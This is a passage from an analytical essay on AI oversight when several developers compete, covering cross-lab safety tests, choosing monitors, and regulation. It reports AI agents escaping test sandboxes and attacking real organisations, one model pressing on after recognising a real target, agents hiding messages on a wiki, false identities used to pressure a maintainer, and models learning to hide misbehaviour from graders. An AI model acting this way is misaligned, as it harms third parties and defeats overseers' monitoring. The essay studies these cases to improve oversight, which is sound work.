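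OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had scored the Claude models unfairly. In one test of resistance to manipulation, the Claude models seemed worse than o3 until the researchers corrected the grader's errors. A developer that knows its own models well can interpret their answers more easily than those of another developer's models, and the same may be true of its grading software.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models raised concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helping people misuse them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. In the tests, every model except o3 also sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In its account of what it learned, OpenAI says the problems largely matched those it was already working on, and it names no serious fault that it had previously missed. Anthropic also tested situations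 that OpenAI had not concentrated on, including whistleblowing and odd behaviour, and OpenAI considered these tests useful.

This is a modest result for the first attempt, but confirmation has some value. Outsiders have little reason to believe a company that reports only minor faults in its own product, but a competitor that looked and found the same faults is more credible. Publishing simultaneously helped, because neither company could soften its report in return for a favorable one. They could still have agreed beforehand to be lenient, and companies that test each other every year would gain more from such an agreement.

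The timing limited the benefit, because all the models were already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. The tests were also so small that they were unlikely to find rare faults. If a model schemes once in 10,000 opportunities, 1,300 runs have about a 12% chance of revealing it.

### Secrecy and the deal that failed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a second exercise, under a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for dangers. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed.

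The terms show what developers are reluctant to share even when they want to cooperate. Excluding unreleased models would have left out the internal research model that escaped its restrictions at OpenAI in September 2026. It would also have prevented either company from warning the other before a release. The promise to delete data protects trade secrets but makes it harder for a tester to check an old result or compare a new model with its predecessor.

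Anthropic and OpenAI already had a history of mistrust. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the 2025 tests because of a dispute over terms of use. The access that lets a rival test a model thoroughly could also let that rival copy the model's skills. Thousands of varied questions sent to Claude might come from a safety team or from someone collecting training data.

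The 2025 exercise was voluntary and went ahead, so Ehsan goes too far in seeing the collapse as a sign of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The companies also continued to cooperate in other ways. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports joint work among the three developers. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that this work had been going on for several weeks by mid-September. They also plan to set up their own safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

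Developers can do some of this testing without an agreement. Anthropic used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations and tasks to test how a model behaves, for its 2026 comparison of six developers' models. Competitors can use Petri to test Claude too. However, this kind of testing covers only models the public can already use, and the tester can't ask the owner to turn off a safeguard that hides how the model itself would behave.

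### Choosing a monitor

A company can monitor its agents with a model from the same family, whose developer can give it fuller access, or with one from another family, which may share fewer of their blind spots. Anderson recommends using a different model from the agent, ideally from another family, because whatever makes many copies misbehave at once might also affect a monitor from the same family. He says monitors are usually different models but less often come from different families.

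Suppose the developer's own monitor can read the agent's internal activity and normally misses 10% of misbehaviour, while a rival's model sees only the agent's actions and misses 30%. But in a fraction h of cases, whatever made the agent misbehave also disables the monitor from its own family. That monitor then misses

h + 0.1(1 − h)

of all misbehaviour. It is better than the rival's model as long as h is below 2/9, or about 22%.

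If h is 10%, the developer's own monitor misses 19% and the rival's misses 30%. If their other misses are independent, the two together miss 5.7%, so a company that can afford two monitors should probably choose one of each kind. These figures are averages, and the cases in which the family fails together may all arrive on the same day, when thousands of agents encounter the same trigger. The rival's monitor is most valuable then, even if it misses more during the rest of the year.

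Letting the outside monitor read the agent's written reasoning could narrow the gap in access, but the monitor may misread an unfamiliar style. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without using words associated with deception. A monitor that had learned to look for explicit statements like o3's could miss the same plan in Opus 4's reasoning.

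Secrecy makes it harder for developers than for their customers to use a competitor's model as a monitor. A bank that uses Claude agents can pay Google for a monitor if it is willing to show Google the records. Anthropic would be far more reluctant to send a competitor the records of agents that write its own research code. Anthropic could instead run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, which would keep the records private and prevent the monitor from changing without warning, as Gemini 3 Flash may have done. However, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the accusations about distillation are true, some of them also learned partly from Claude, which would make them less independent as monitors of Claude.

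How a company uses the checker may matter as much as who built it. Anderson warns that if developers reward a model for satisfying a grader, it may learn to hide misbehaviour from that grader instead of stopping. A developer could therefore train with one checker and keep another, from a different model family, for tests whose results never affect the model's rewards. If the developer retrains models until they pass the second checker, that checker will gradually become less useful too.

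A monitor that watches one agent at a time cannot detect some kinds of misbehaviour. Anderson cites a hacking group, GTG-1002, that divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Even a Gemini monitor might have found nothing wrong in a single agent's record. To recognise such a plan, a monitor has to see what all the agents are doing. If the group had used agents from three developers, no developer would have had the complete record.

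## Outside oversight of many developers at once

A developer can examine its own systems in detail but sees little of its rivals'. Governments, auditors, journalists and independent researchers can examine every developer's systems, but with fewer staff and less access. Having only one developer to watch would make some parts of their work easier and others harder.

### Five steps of oversight

To control a dangerous system, outsiders have to see that something is wrong, compare the system with others, decide what its developer must change, stop the system if necessary, and establish who is to blame.

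| Step | How several developers could help | How they could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | One company's disclosure can prompt others to search | Inspectors have more companies to cover |
| Comparing | Outsiders can give rival models the same test | Companies share different amounts of information |
| Deciding | One company's precautions prove that others could take them | Companies answer to different laws |
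| Stopping | Customers can switch, so closing one service costs less | The other companies carry on |
| Assigning blame | Companies have a reason to expose each other's faults | Nobody may know whose agent did what |

The steps depend on one another. A regulator with the power to shut down a model can't act in time if nobody outside the company knows about the fault.

### The disclosures of July 2026

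On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

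Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during its tests. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August. OpenAI was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it seems to have learned about the website attack only because Anthropic, a competitor, had searched its own records.

A sole developer would probably have searched its records after such an attack too, and might have found the faulty tests. But finding them would have depended on that one company's search, and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent testing organisation, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

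Disclosure is a best-shot protection against a fault that developers share, because one company's report can warn them all. If each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of finding and reporting the fault, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will.

### Four announcements of one fault

Meta and Google had also used Irregular's tests, and their models had also broken into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, but the public learned about the incidents in stages over seven weeks, with Google's last. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented. When a supplier waits for every customer, having more of them can delay publication, because the slowest one sets the date.

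Irregular had fixed the fault before the first announcement, so in this case the delay probably didn't leave it unfixed for longer. But for weeks the delay made it look as though several developers had separately lost control of their models, when all four announcements resulted from one supplier's faulty test.

But the supplier's mistake doesn't fully explain the incidents. Irregular argues that its main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. In July, Anthropic also considered its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but it had changed its mind by September. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Quick publication warned other developers,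 but the first explanation understated the models' part in the incidents, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the records too.

### Giving rival models the same test

A test can take months to build but much less time to repeat. If building it takes ten weeks and running it on one developer's models takes two, testing one developer takes 12 weeks and testing five takes 20, or four weeks each. Comparing released models is therefore one part of oversight that takes less time per developer as the number of developers grows.

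The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a comparison in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that seven models attempted 122 times in total, with internet access and some safeguards off. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a result at least this favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol would occur about 2% of the time. However, some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public. The runs were therefore not independent, and the real difference between the models may be smaller.

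Without GPT-5.6 Sol's results, Anthropic could have argued that any capable model would behave this way in such an exercise. But AISI, the overseer, had caused the incident it was reporting. It had not told the agents what they could use the internet for, and it had no live monitoring designed for the test. Testing more developers' models creates more chances for such accidents. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were one in 20,000, a series of 3,000 runs would have a 14% chance of causing at least one incident, and five such series would have a 53% chance.

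Outsiders can also compare what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked five developers whether outside safety tests had finished before or after they deployed a model widely within the company. One said before and another said after. Either answer might have seemed normal by itself. Nobody had checked whether the answers were true. Companies can also withhold information outsiders need. Fortune (2025) reports that Google published a six-page safety document three weeks after making Gemini 2.5 Pro available, and that British lawmakers then accused the company of breaking a promise to governments. Google also refused to confirm whether bodies such as AISI had taken part in the testing.

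### Employees and independent researchers

Employees often know about a problem long before outsiders do. If there are several developers, someone who resigns in protest can still find work in the field, so speaking out is less risky. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic saying that the industry had put competition ahead of safety. Objections from current employees can also work. OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Neither case proves that the availability of other employers made a difference. Employees may still keep quiet because they own shares that would lose value, or because a rival may not want to hire someone who has publicly criticised an employer.

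Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German wiki as a private message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits (Fortune, 2026). According to Willison, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, for ideas about where such agents might be hiding. If OpenAI had been the only developer, the researchers would have needed its own model for this help, and OpenAI could have cut off their access.

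But having several developers makes it harder to tell whose agents are responsible. About half the accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, which suggests they belonged to its agents, but anyone can choose such a name. Researchers at Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, later found signs that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to them. If only one company were training such agents, there would be little doubt about whose they were.

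### Too few inspectors

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Very few independent people can check that work from the inside. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which also agreed to spend at least eight weeks investigating Anthropic's incidents. AISI planned to ask METR to review AISI's own incident.

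Outside investigators have to learn each developer's software, records and staff, so their work grows with the number of developers. If a team needs a month per company, it will spend five months on five companies before any investigation begins. Merging the developers would reduce this work but not necessarily the number of incidents, because a single company running as many agents might have just as many accidents. New York plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering some of its rules, which may solve the funding problem, but people with the right skills would still be scarce.

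A developer's response to an accident can also make oversight harder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents. The pause was sensible because some of the test environments had leaked, but it left outsiders knowing less about the next models.

### Stopping one developer, and recalling open weights

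Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic separately paused some training in 2026. If each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given month, the chance of at least one disaster that month is 4.9%. Stopping one developer lowers this only to 3.9%, and the reduction may be smaller if its staff and customers move to a more careless rival.

Stopping one developer works much better when the fault is specific to its models. A government would hesitate to switch off a system that every hospital and bank depended on, even if it suspected a serious flaw. The decision would be easier if four other companies could take over most of the work. Having several developers therefore helps a government deal with one bad model, but it makes a danger that they all share harder to address.

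A company that publishes its model's weights cannot correct or withdraw every copy, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. It can only release a better version and ask people to stop using the old one. Suppose 10,000 organisations have downloaded a faulty model, and 99% of them delete it on request. If all the organisations use the model equally and the fault causes accidents in proportion to use, the recall prevents 99% of the accidents. But if the model can help make a weapon, a terrorist needs only one of the 100 remaining copies.

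Governments therefore have to do most of their checking before the weights are released. Open weights still help outsiders examine and compare models, because outsiders can study the exact model without permission and the developer can't quietly change it during an investigation. This helps most with faults that people can fix or work around after the release, and helps little when a single remaining copy can cause a disaster.

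### Harm that belongs to no single company

In July, during AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, which was one of its two unauthorised actions. That developer was probably Anthropic, since AISI attributes all the other unauthorised actions to Mythos 5. No serious harm resulted, but if it had, each company could have blamed the other's agent, and both could have blamed AISI for allowing internet access.

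*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a more complicated hypothetical case. In 2030, a person asks a Claude agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a GPT model and sends out cheap Qwen agents to survey nearby networks. An Alexa system and a mapping company's AI also take part. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The companies' systems all report that they followed the rules, the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the Claude agent that approved the connection.

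Even when investigators can trace every action, dividing liability among companies can weaken each one's reason to be careful. Suppose an interaction between three developers' agents will cause $90 million of damage, and any one of the developers could prevent it by spending $40 million. A company that had to pay for all the damage would spend the $40 million. If a court would divide the damages equally, each company would rather pay its $30 million share. Making each company liable for the full amount would solve this but could ruin a firm that played a small part, especially if the others were abroad or bankrupt.

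### What the rules cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. All of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Otherwise the two laws are similar, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028.

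The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. It also allows the European Commission to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

International promises are looser. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US announced talks with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details.

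| Rule | Whom it covers | What it offers against shared faults or harmful interaction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold, with more duties for large ones | One office receives every company's reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies, if they operate in New York | A new office receives reports and can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An auditor with several clients might notice a shared fault |
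| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | A voluntary code lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as sources of risk |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents |
| US-China talks | The two governments | A channel for incidents could carry warnings between them |

California's definitions best fit an accident involving a single developer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident involving a frontier model". Suppose five developers' models share a flaw, and criminals exploit it in each model to steal $300 million in a separate attack. The losses total $1.5 billion, but they don't meet the threshold unless a court treats the attacks as one incident.

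The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This could excuse everyone if many agents each contributed a little, though not if each model's contribution was material. The law does not specifically require a company's framework to cover how its agents interact with a rival's.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July probably did not count as critical under this law. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models did not try to deceive Anthropic. The disclosures were therefore at least partly voluntary. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, a rule that would cover more cases.

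Even when a company has to file a report, the public can't obtain it through a records request (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary, but it will omit company names, so readers won't be able to compare developers. State officials could spot the same fault in five companies' reports, but the law doesn't require them to look for it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

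The whistleblower protections are also narrow. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem in another team's model may have to rely on general employment law.

Some companies may escape these rules altogether. A firm that adapts an open-weight model using fewer than 10^26 calculations of its own probably isn't a frontier developer under California's definition, even if its changes remove the safeguards. States would also struggle to collect fines from foreign companies with no local office. The US rules might not last, because a White House order is intended to limit state regulation of AI. New York passed its law despite that order, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

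### One joint project or several

Governments could simplify oversight by reducing the number of developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading Western efforts into one. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it could either ease or intensify the race with China. A larger lead might give the project time to be careful, or the project might alarm China into moving faster. The effect on theft is also uncertain, because a government could guard one project more closely but spies would have more reason to attack it.

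Forethought tentatively opposes a merger because it would concentrate power. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a few people could seize a country by replacing soldiers and officials with AI, building secret loyalties into systems that others use, or keeping the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves.

Having several developers helps most with the problem of exclusive access, since nobody has exclusive access if rivals have comparable systems. The effect on secret loyalties is mixed. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of releasing a model with a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. But a secret loyalty gives whoever it serves much less power if four comparable models exist than if the model is the only one available, and rivals could help look for it.

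A joint project would give inspectors one set of records and one place to stop the work. It would also remove the rival models and disclosures that made the summer of 2026 informative. If a government ran the project, its inspectors might have to criticise their own employer, perhaps about matters it considered secret. A Western project would not cover Chinese developers or the open-weight models already in circulation. A single inspectorate with staff inside every major Western developer would keep most of the benefits of comparing developers, but it would need more trained people than are available now.

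### Proposals for overseeing the whole system

Sharing information about incidents is the least ambitious proposal, and companies have been promising it for years. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes information sharing as one purpose of the Frontier Model Forum, which Google had just launched with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three years later, Irregular was still calling for clearer ways for organisations to share evidence. It suggests that companies agree in advance on how to exchange transcripts, which is practical because lawyers may otherwise spend days during an emergency deciding what they can send.

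Reporting rules also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. As The Next Web points out, a company's duty to report begins only when it knows about an incident, so a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Suppose a search costs $5 million and has an even chance of finding an incident that would cost the company $20 million once disclosed. Searching then costs $15 million on average. If the same incident would cost $60 million when exposed by outsiders, not searching is cheaper on average as long as outsiders have less than a 50% chance of finding it. Rivals and independent researchers raise that chance. Regulators could also reduce penalties for faults that companies find themselves, or require all developers to search after one reports a serious incident.

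A more ambitious idea is to give AI agents identities. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting agent, with consistent goals, that the law can reward or punish. They propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Only actions that carried its digital certificate would count as the company's, so investigators could trace each certified action to the owners.

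Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. The agents that manage an A-corp need its money and computing power for their goals, so they have reason to keep control away from agents with other goals. A-corps that fail to do this should eventually go bankrupt. The survivors would respond to fines, which would leave them less to spend. But this selection could take years, and a powerful agent with bad goals could do a lot of harm before its A-corp went bankrupt.

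Certificates also do little to control agents that hide their identity. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure a software maintainer, and an agent willing to do that would not present a certificate. The scheme would therefore need websites, banks and cloud companies to turn away uncertified agents, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Thieves could steal certificates, and agents could operate from countries that don't require them. Letting AI-run companies accumulate property might also speed up the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

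*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents while they work, since training cannot guarantee how they will behave together. Its main tool is a governance graph, a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how people and AI systems record and review the evidence. Monitoring, rewards and penalties should make obeying the rules each agent's best choice. For example, a booking site could use such a system to stop hotels' agents from colluding to keep prices high. If collusion earns a hotel an extra $12,000 a week and the site detects it one week in five, the fine must exceed $60,000 to make collusion unprofitable.

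A fine has to be larger to deter violations that are harder to detect, and tacit collusion is very hard to detect. Fines also deter only agents or principals that care about money. An agent with a hidden goal might accept the penalty to pursue that goal. Monitors that are themselves AI models may share the agents' blind spots, so the site would need different kinds of monitors.

Above all, somebody needs authority over every agent involved. A booking site has authority over the agents that trade there, but hotels could move to a site with looser rules, and nobody has authority over agents that meet on the open internet. Governments could require every large platform to enforce the same basic rules, but they would first have to agree with one another.
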